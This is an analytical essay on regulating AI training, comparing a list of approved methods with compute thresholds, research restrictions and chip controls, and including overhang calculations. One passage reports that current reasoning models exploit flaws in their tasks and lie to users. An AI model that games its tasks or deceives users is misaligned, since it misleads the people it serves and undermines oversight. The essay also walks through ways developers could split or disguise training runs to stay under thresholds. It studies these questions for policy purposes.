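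Heavy inference on one hard problem would not need the large clusters that inspectors already monitor. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, a third of the figure for training. For the model with 20 billion parameters in the inspection example, 10 million tokens would take about 4 × 10^17 FLOP. Sixteen H100s, working at a tenth of their rated speed, could do that more than 300 times a day. Barnett raises the possibility that heavy inference would need large clusters, and that would be true for anyone who wanted a workforce of a million AI agents.

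#### What a list can still do

An approved list has some influence over inference, because models have to learn to use long reasoning well. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated that an ordinary model would have needed around ten times as much pre-training, with a range from 1 to 100 times, to match early reasoning models on science and math tests. The reasoning models probably took less than 20 percent more training compute. Data from Anthropic's models suggested that about half the gain came from the additional training and half from longer thinking.

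A list written in early 2024 could have excluded reasoning training, and models would probably have made poorer use of long reasoning. A FLOP limit alone would have allowed the whole gain. A list written today with a simple cut-off date would include reasoning training, so a list's advantage over a FLOP limit now applies only to later methods. Teams of agents may be an example. Anson Ho and Jean-Stanislas Denain wrote in August 2025, in a summary on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, that many such teams relied on elaborate prompts but that this was unlikely to last. If developers instead train models to work together, a list could cover that training.

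The simplest response to the remaining gains is to leave a margin. Regulators who expect inference to add as much capability as a tenfold increase in training compute can set the strict threshold ten times lower. Ord suggests a second, lower threshold for models whose post-training prepares them for long inference. He is less hopeful about adding inference to the FLOP count, because the same model would then be above or below the threshold depending on what each user did with it.

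Governments could also regulate inference directly. Ansari describes 20 ways to do so, including metering tokens, limiting how many requests a customer can make, and shutting down a deployment. Commercial providers already have the basic technology for 15 of them. But Ansari judges none of the 20 adequate against a capable government that runs the models itself. A provider's controls also don't affect someone running a downloaded copy of the model.

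Restricting publication would slow the spread of new inference techniques, but asking a model the same question many times is already a widely known technique. Slowing chip development would do more to limit gains from inference than gains from training, because users pay for inference again with every task. If chip performance per dollar keeps growing by a factor of 1.3 each year, a fixed budget will buy about 14 times as much inference after ten years. By Ord's rule, that is worth about a sixfold increase in training compute. I don't think preventing that gain would justify ten years of more expensive computing for everyone, particularly when a lower training threshold could offset it.

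### Small changes to powerful models

Post-training changes a model's parameters, so an approved list covers any post-training run above the monitored threshold. But useful runs can be much smaller. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) cites UL2R, a technique that greatly improved a language model's performance on some tasks using between 0.1 and 1 percent of the compute used in pre-training. For DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, that range would be 3 × 10^21 to 3 × 10^22 FLOP. Roughly the lower half of that range falls below the MIRI draft's monitored threshold.

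A developer could also split a project into several runs. The draft's thresholds apply to each run, and its definition of a run doesn't say whether successive runs on the same model add up. If they don't, ten runs of 9 × 10^21 FLOP would give a model 9 × 10^22 FLOP of additional training without approval. Regulators could prevent this by adding up all the fine-tuning a model receives. Pistillo and Villalobos also recommend keeping a running total, but they would ignore it until it exceeded 15 percent of the model's original training compute. For DeepSeek-V3, that would be about 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP, so the ten runs together would still fall below the threshold.

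Distillation, which trains one model on another's output, also saves compute. Pistillo and Villalobos present data in which the best distilled models match ordinary ones with 60 percent less compute, and advise regulators to plan for savings of up to tenfold.

Distillation can also make the gains from inference permanent. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the game Go. The program played 25,000 games against itself, searching through possible moves and replies before each turn. The search made it stronger than the underlying model alone. DeepMind then trained the model to predict the moves that the search had favored, so the next version started from a higher level. It repeated this process many times. Developers can do something similar with language models by having them work on math problems at length and training them on the correct solutions.

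The MIRI draft counts "iterative self-play" as training. But a developer could first generate solutions on chips supposedly serving customers, then train a model on those solutions and declare only the training. The EU AI Act is clearer about this because its recitals count the generation of synthetic data toward a model's training compute.

#### Counting the parent model

Regulators could respond by changing what counts toward the compute threshold. Suppose someone has a copy of DeepSeek-V3 and enough chips for 5 × 10^21 FLOP. They could fine-tune the model or train a small new one on its output. The table compares both projects under different counting rules, with the MIRI draft's other thresholds unchanged.

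| What regulators count | Fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3 | Training a new model on its output |
|---|---|---|
| The new run only | No approval needed | No approval needed |
| The new run, with a monitored threshold of 10^21 FLOP for post-training | Approval and listed methods | No approval needed, unless distillation counts as post-training |
| Fine-tuning above 15 percent of the parent's compute, and distillation at up to ten times its actual FLOP | No approval needed | Approval and listed methods if the full tenfold adjustment applies |
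| The new run plus all the parent's compute | Banned | Banned |

The third rule combines two recommendations by Pistillo and Villalobos, who were writing about laws that impose reporting and testing duties. EU guidelines use a similar percentage: a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes responsible for it as a new model if the change takes more than a third of the original training compute, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Percentages are a sensible way to decide who has legal duties, but they work badly as a limit on capability, because the more compute went into the parent model, the more a developer may add while staying under the threshold. For DeepSeek-V3, a third would be 10^24 FLOP, ten times the MIRI draft's cap on post-training.

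Counting all the parent model's compute toward a modified version's total would instead forbid even the smallest change to any existing model above the strict threshold. A hospital could keep using such a model but couldn't adapt it to its own records.

A better rule would treat old and new models differently. For models trained after the rule begins, regulators could apply the strict threshold to total training compute, including the parent model's. This would add little burden because every legal parent would start below that threshold. Older models would need a separate, low threshold for post-training, and distillation from them should count as post-training. Enforcement would still depend heavily on developers' honesty. Sixteen H100s can perform 10^21 FLOP in about 18 hours, and Ansari noted in April that no regulator in the EU, the United States or Britain had an independent way to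 check whether developers had used distillation or fine-tuning to get around a threshold.

Governments also can't take back models that people have already downloaded. Barnett notes that the parameters of the leading open models fit in about a terabyte, and a country that deleted every copy of a model probably couldn't prove it to a rival. Restricting the release of parameters before a rule takes effect may therefore matter more than restricting papers afterward.

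Restricting publication would limit new post-training methods better than an approved list would, because people could use one good paper to improve thousands of copies of a model in training runs too small to inspect. A FLOP limit without a list would also miss these runs, but a government that uses the list instead of research limits chooses to leave that gap open. Restricting publication would do little about distillation, which researchers described in detail in 2015. Restricting chip development would do little about distillation or new post-training methods, because people can use hardware they already own.

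### AI outside deep learning

All of these gains build on deep learning. A different kind of AI might need much less computation, or no training in the usual sense. Scher and colleagues mention several candidates in the notes to their draft. Genetic algorithms improve a system by repeatedly altering it and keeping the best versions. Connectomics maps the wiring of brains, which someone might try to copy. "Good old-fashioned AI" relies on rules and logic that programmers write.

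If such a method needed a lot of compute, an approved list would handle it better than a FLOP limit alone. The draft's definition of a training run includes any search that optimizes a model's parameters, so a large genetic algorithm would need approval, and inspectors would refuse it until regulators had added it to the list. A FLOP limit alone would let developers use the method up to the cap, even though the cap reflects experience with deep learning and nobody would know what the new method could do at that scale.

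Other approaches might fall outside the definition. A system of handwritten rules has no trained parameters, and a copy of a brain could get its parameters from measurements. Regulators could extend the rule to any large computation used to build an AI system, but the rule would still miss a method that runs on a few ordinary computers. An approved list might encourage people to look for such a method. Scher and colleagues worry that if an agreement banned only machine learning, researchers would turn to kinds of AI that the ban didn't cover.

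It is hard to say how likely researchers are to find much more efficient training methods. Scher and colleagues argue that such methods must be possible because people learn from far less data than today's models do. That is a reasonable argument that the methods exist, but it isn't evidence that anyone is close to finding them. Barnett calls the possibility "more speculative" than continued progress with current methods.

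Only restrictions on research would address a method that needs very little compute, since slower chip development would not help if the method ran on ordinary computers. These restrictions would have to be extremely broad, perhaps covering parts of neuroscience as well as most of AI, and a few people could still do the work in private. The MIRI draft allows for restricting these fields if they begin to look dangerous, which seems wiser than restricting them all from the start.

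### Countries that do not join

A limit on training applies only in countries that enforce it. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the rule elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

No compute limit binds countries outside the agreement, but open research makes this a bigger problem for an approved list. Scientists in member countries would keep publishing better methods, which only outsiders could use in large runs. With listed methods, a run at the strict threshold takes 1,000 H100s about a month at 40 percent of their rated speed. If the published methods become three times as efficient each year, after three years an outside country could match the result in the same time with about 37 H100s.

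Restricting publication would deny outsiders this help, as long as nearly every country with strong AI research took part. If even one of them stayed out and kept publishing, developers everywhere could read the results. Researchers might also move there, as Barnett warns. An approved list depends less on wide participation, because member countries can keep a new method out of their own large runs no matter where it came from.

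Controlling chip sales would probably do more than controlling chip design. Under the MIRI draft, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or the machines that make them to countries outside the agreement. Outsiders could still rent chips in monitored data centers, though members could forbid that as well. This would give countries a reason to join, because members could own large clusters. A freeze on chip design would help mainly by limiting how powerful smuggled chips could be.

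These controls work best early on, because Barnett expects that some governments might stockpile chips if they saw a ban coming, and the number they need falls every year that research continues. Under the MIRI draft, if sanctions and other pressure failed, members could as a last resort sabotage a project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data center. They would have to find the project first, which could be hard if it used only 37 H100s, since those would fit in a couple of server racks.

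## Effects on research, competition and the end of the rule

The rule has drawbacks even if everyone follows it. Researchers can't test new ideas at full scale, and when the rule ends, companies may adopt years of unused methods at once.

### What researchers could still do

The MIRI draft lets anyone train with any method up to 10^22 FLOP. That is enough to train a new model with about 9 billion parameters, using the common rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, or to fine-tune an existing 100-billion-parameter model on about 17 billion tokens. A university group could invent an optimizer, test it at that size, publish the results and teach it to students, but it couldn't find out whether the optimizer works in a run ten times larger.

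Much safety research doesn't need a training run above the threshold. Researchers who look for dangerous abilities in a model, or trace how it arrives at an answer, work with models that have already been trained. Many fine-tuning experiments would also stay below the threshold. The list of approved methods would mainly delay work on safer ways to build a model from scratch, such as an architecture that is easier to understand. Size matters a great deal for that work, since a small model might be easy to understand only because it can do so little.

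In 2023, Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism organized a debate about pausing AI. A major dispute was how much safety research depends on more capable models. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, Nora Belrose argued that people who worked on AI safety before there were interesting models to study had started lines of research that still confuse the field. Daniel Filan replied that some of that early work had held up.

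Belrose's argument has less force against an approved list. A list adopted now would leave researchers free to study existing models, which are much stronger than those of 2023. If the FLOP limit were high, companies could also train larger models with familiar methods. They couldn't do so under the MIRI draft because its FLOP limit is low.

Carlsmith thinks the main purpose of slowing AI should be to make time for safety research on real systems. He especially emphasizes research done by AI, because human researchers are scarce and slow. A list of approved training methods wouldn't restrict this research, since it doesn't cover running a finished model. Scher and colleagues are less hopeful about automated safety research, because they think early models may not solve the problem quickly and more capable ones would be riskier to build.

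### A narrow exemption for safety

The MIRI draft exempts safety evaluations from its limits on the size of a run but not from its restrictions on methods, so a government that wanted to test safer training methods would have to extend the exemption. A project's purpose would be a poor basis for deciding whether it qualifies. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to guide training, came partly from safety research and also helped turn language models into popular products. A company could truthfully describe a similar method as safety work and still want it mainly for commercial reasons.

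Regulators could limit the size of exempt runs instead. If the new method is e times as efficient as the listed ones, an exempt run of F FLOP would do no better than the largest legal run, at the strict threshold S, as long as

F ≤ S / e.

If S is 10^24 FLOP and a method might be ten times as efficient, an exempt run could use 10^23 FLOP, ten times what anyone may use without approval. But regulators wouldn't know the efficiency gain, e, in advance. A tenfold margin could be far too small, because Gundlach and colleagues estimated a 352-fold gain for the Transformer. Regulators could start with smaller runs, as in tests for admission.

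They could also require researchers to keep the model at a monitored site, delete it afterward and stay within a yearly total. A total of 10^24 FLOP would cover ten runs of 10^23, at a cost of around a million dollars by MIRI's estimate.

These conditions would keep the model from spreading, but not the knowledge of which method worked. If the result were published, every company would learn which method to ask regulators to approve, and countries outside the agreement would learn which one to use. Keeping the result secret would prevent this, but the government would then be restricting publication, which this form of the rule is supposed to avoid.

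### Old methods and their faults

A list with a cut-off date permits methods because they are old, regardless of their faults. Scher and colleagues note that current models, especially those trained to reason, tend to exploit flaws in their tasks and lie to users, despite developers' efforts to prevent it. A company that found a training method without these problems would have to wait for approval, while its competitors could legally keep using the faulty ones.

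Familiar training methods have the advantage that engineers know many of the ways they fail, whereas a replacement might fail in ways nobody has seen. In a discussion of *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, an essay written in 2023 and published later, one commenter suggests that further progress might make models' written text a less reliable guide to their thinking. If companies couldn't train new models, they might build better systems around the existing ones, which the commenter considers the best chance of keeping AI under control. But the commenter also worries that a pause on large models could push researchers toward kinds of AI that are harder to control.

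An approved list could lead companies to invest in listed architectures, because they could use them in large runs. It could also give other researchers a reason to look for effective methods that stay below the monitored threshold and so don't need approval. If they succeeded, the threshold would become less useful.

Old methods also waste computing power. If regulators refused a method that would have halved the compute needed for a run at the MIRI draft's strict threshold, the waste would be about half a million dollars, which is small compared with the risks the draft is meant to prevent. At a limit like Aguirre's 10^27 FLOP, where one run might cost a billion dollars, the waste would be $500 million, and companies would press much harder for approval.

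### Established companies

Some of the cost of approval doesn't depend on the size of the run. If a company spent $200,000 on engineers and lawyers to prepare its code for inspection, that would add about a fifth to the cost of a run at the strict threshold. A run just above 10^22 FLOP costs about $10,000, so approval would cost 20 times as much as the run. Small companies would probably stay below the threshold or use someone else's model.

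Drug regulation offers some evidence of how requiring approval affects research and competition. American companies need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they sell a new drug. In *Regulation and Firm Size* (1990), the economist Lacy Glenn Thomas found that FDA rules severely reduced the research productivity of smaller drug companies. Larger companies also became somewhat less productive, but they gained more from the weaker competition than they lost.

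In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), Ariel Dora Stern found that the first company to seek approval for a new type of high-risk medical device waited about seven months (34 percent) longer than the next company with a similar product. Small companies were less likely to go first. The delays had little to do with how novel the technology was, and they shrank when the FDA published objective guidelines. AI regulators could therefore help newcomers by publishing their tests for new methods, including how they measure efficiency.

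A device maker gets approval for its own product, but once an AI company got a training method onto a public list, any competitor could use it unless the inventor held a patent. AI companies would therefore have less reason than device makers to pay for the tests, so regulators might have to pay for them.

Publishing the list of approved methods would probably also erode the largest developers' technical lead, because everyone would have the same methods. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* notes that a cap on training compute can have a similar effect. Whether a list helps or hurts established companies may depend on how regulators treat secret methods. If companies could submit secret methods before the cut-off date and regulators kept the entries confidential, the largest developers would have legal techniques that nobody else could use. Newcomers couldn't respond by inventing something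 better, because they would need approval to use it. If regulators published every entry, companies might hold back their best methods until the rule ended.

### Power over the list

Carlsmith's main worry about efforts to slow AI is that they could concentrate power. He is less concerned about domestic regulators, because an agency can approve or refuse a technology without controlling it. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft but doesn't build them, and manufacturers can still compete under its rules.

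An agency in charge of the list of approved methods could be separate from developers in the same way, but its officials would still have considerable power over them. They could delay approval of a method that one company badly needed, perhaps because the government disliked the company's owner. Deadlines, published reasons for decisions and a right of appeal would make this harder.

Carlsmith sees a more serious problem between rival countries, because there is no neutral agency to judge their projects. If the United States wanted permission for a new stage of AI development, it might have to show its most sensitive techniques to a body with Chinese staff, and it would expect the secrets to leak. The countries could avoid this by approving nothing or by sharing their secrets freely. They might share them through a single joint project, but whoever controlled that project would have enormous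 power.

Combining an approved list with open research avoids part of this problem, because both governments can read a published paper, repeat its experiments and judge the method without seeing anyone's secrets. Inspectors would still see private code and data when they checked a run, but the governments wouldn't need to see them to decide which methods to list.

However, the United States would give up much of any lead that came from better methods. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would cede the American lead in AI, and they accept this to avoid a race to superintelligence. Carlsmith thinks people who discuss AI safety have been too reluctant to admit that restraint could help authoritarian countries catch up with democracies.

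Quintin Pope argued in the 2023 debate that AI already tends to centralize power. According to Astral Codex Ten, he would support rules that helped small labs catch up, but opposed rules that left AI to a few supposedly safer companies. Whether an approval rule meets that standard depends largely on its compute threshold. A threshold of 10^22 FLOP would require many small labs to get approval for their most ambitious models, while a threshold of 10^25 would mostly affect large companies.

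Carlsmith suggests limiting abuse by dividing oversight among independent bodies, requiring transparency, and adding sunset clauses, which end a rule on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it. A sunset clause would limit how long officials held power over the list of approved methods, but it could also end the list abruptly.

### What builds up unused

An overhang is the gap between what developers could do and what the rules let them do. In the 2023 debate, the concern was mostly about chips. Astral Codex Ten explained that chips would keep improving during a pause, so companies would rush to train much more powerful models when it ended. Gradual progress seemed safer because developers could find and fix problems in simpler systems first.

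Under an approved list, training methods go unused as well as chips. The table shows how much a fixed budget could gain from the unused methods and from the unused chips if a rule lasted five years. It assumes that methods become three times as efficient each year where research is legal, that chips deliver 1.3 times as much performance per dollar each year where chip development is legal, and that the bans work perfectly. Every row includes a FLOP limit.

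| Rule for five years | Unused gain from methods | Unused gain from chips | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved list | 243-fold | 3.7-fold | About 900-fold |
| Approved list and chip freeze | 243-fold | None | 243-fold |
| Research ban | None | 3.7-fold | 3.7-fold |
| Research ban and chip freeze | None | None | None |

Some research would continue in secret under a ban, so the ban's overhang would be larger than the table shows. Companies that could afford to exceed the FLOP limit when the rule began could do so as soon as it ended, which would add to the jump in every row. Even so, the approved list leaves by far the largest overhang. A chip freeze would reduce it only slightly because most of the gain comes from methods.

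If regulators abolished the list but kept the FLOP limit, the jump would be smaller, because people would already be using the new methods in small runs. Until small runs catch up with the largest legal ones, abolishing the list after t years improves the best legal model by g^t, where g is again the yearly improvement in methods. After that, large runs can beat small ones only by using more FLOP, so with M as the monitored threshold,

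jump = the smaller of g^t and S/M.

Under the MIRI draft, the jump can't exceed 100. A narrower gap between the thresholds would reduce it further but shorten the freeze.

Unlisted methods also help a country that leaves the agreement. If training a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP with listed methods, 1,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their rated speed would need eight years. With unlisted methods 243 times as efficient, they would need 12 days. Under a research ban, the country would first have to develop those methods. The MIRI draft's optional cap on chip production is meant to prevent such a rapid breakout, but halving the number of chips would only lengthen the run from 12 days to 24.

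### Whether progress would jump

Some writers doubt that progress would catch up quickly after a restriction ended. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searched several hundred graphs for cases where something external paused progress and rapid catch-up followed. The closest match was the land speed record, which hardly improved between 1939 and 1963. World War II interrupted attempts, and meanwhile engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. After a jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, speeds rose very quickly for two years, though not quite to the earlier trend.

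The essay suggests that such cases are rare because governments seldom lift a restriction completely, investors and talented people leave a restricted field, and suppliers may slow down when a major customer stops growing. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* similarly argues that an AI pause would reduce investment in chips, algorithms and supporting infrastructure together, so companies probably couldn't catch up immediately.

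These reasons apply less well to an approved list. Companies could still sell AI services and buy chips, and researchers could build careers on new methods. One commenter on the second essay thinks that if a pause covered only the largest models and other research continued, about 90 percent of the overhang problem would remain. The figure is a guess, but such a pause would closely resemble an approved list.

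Another commenter estimates that a three-year pause could make the next large run effectively about 32,000 times larger, assuming a 64-fold gain from chips, another 64-fold gain from algorithms and eight times as much spending. At the growth rates in the table, chips and algorithms would together give a gain of about 59-fold. The same increase in spending would raise it to about 470-fold, which is much less alarming but still a large jump.

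Companies would also need time to use it. *Cruxes for overhang* points out that developers learn from each large run how to do a larger one. But *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) finds that some advances improve models even at low compute. Companies could probably adopt those almost immediately after the list ended, because small experiments would have shown how to use them. Methods that help only at scale, which Gundlach and colleagues credit with most past gains, would take longer to adopt and have less predictable effects.

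A pause may still be worthwhile even if capabilities jump when it ends. Suppose gradual progress through the most dangerous levels of capability would have taken two years, but after a five-year pause companies pass through them in one. Safety researchers would lose a year with those models but gain five years to prepare. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* considers it unlikely that companies would use up a large overhang fast enough to cancel the benefit. But *Cruxes for overhang* argues that time is most valuable late in development, when researchers can work with more powerful models and understand the dangers better. The five years of preparation may therefore not make up for the lost year.

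### Admitting methods gradually

Governments can reduce the jump by loosening the rule in steps. *Cruxes for overhang* prefers a gradually rising limit, or safety tests for each large run, to a limit that expires. Carlsmith also wants safety standards to keep applying at each new level of capability. Scher and colleagues would require more before lifting any restrictions, perhaps including years of successful safety research and a consensus that its methods work for superintelligence.

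Suppose research triples the efficiency of the best training methods each year, and regulators freeze the approved list for five years. The best methods are then 243 times as efficient as the listed ones. If regulators then admit enough methods to triple efficiency each year, they only keep pace with new research, and the backlog stays the same size. If they let efficiency rise ninefold a year, the backlog shrinks by a factor of three each year and disappears after five, but they have to accept progress at twice the normal rate during those years.

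A simpler approach is to approve each method a fixed time after its publication, unless regulators find evidence of danger. If methods improved threefold a year, a two-year delay would keep the backlog at around ninefold however long the rule lasted. Safety researchers would have two years to study each method in small models before anyone used it in a large one. But regulators would give up the freeze, and models would improve about as quickly as under a FLOP limit alone, with a two-year lag.

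If the government lowered the FLOP limit each time it approved a new method, it would preserve the freeze and still let companies gain experience with new methods in fairly large runs. But if it later removed the FLOP limit as well, the total jump would be as large as before, because companies would have more unused computing power instead of unused methods.

How fast to proceed also depends on the harm caused by delay. Carlsmith notes that about 0.75 percent of people die each year, and he assumes a yearly risk of about 0.1 percent that something other than AI destroys civilization or permanently ruins its prospects. He calculates that even if safe superintelligence could eliminate both dangers, another year of delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks a reduction of that size would be easy to achieve for at least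 the first few years. It would be harder if the list of approved methods prevented the experiments that make AI safer.

Politics could also interrupt a gradual schedule. According to Astral Codex Ten, Matthew Barnett warned in the 2023 debate that temporary bans can become permanent. Under the MIRI draft, repeated American or Chinese vetoes could let the backlog grow until one of the two countries left the agreement. Admitting methods automatically after two years would make this less likely, but regulators would then have to recognize a dangerous method in time to stop it, as they would with a list of forbidden methods.
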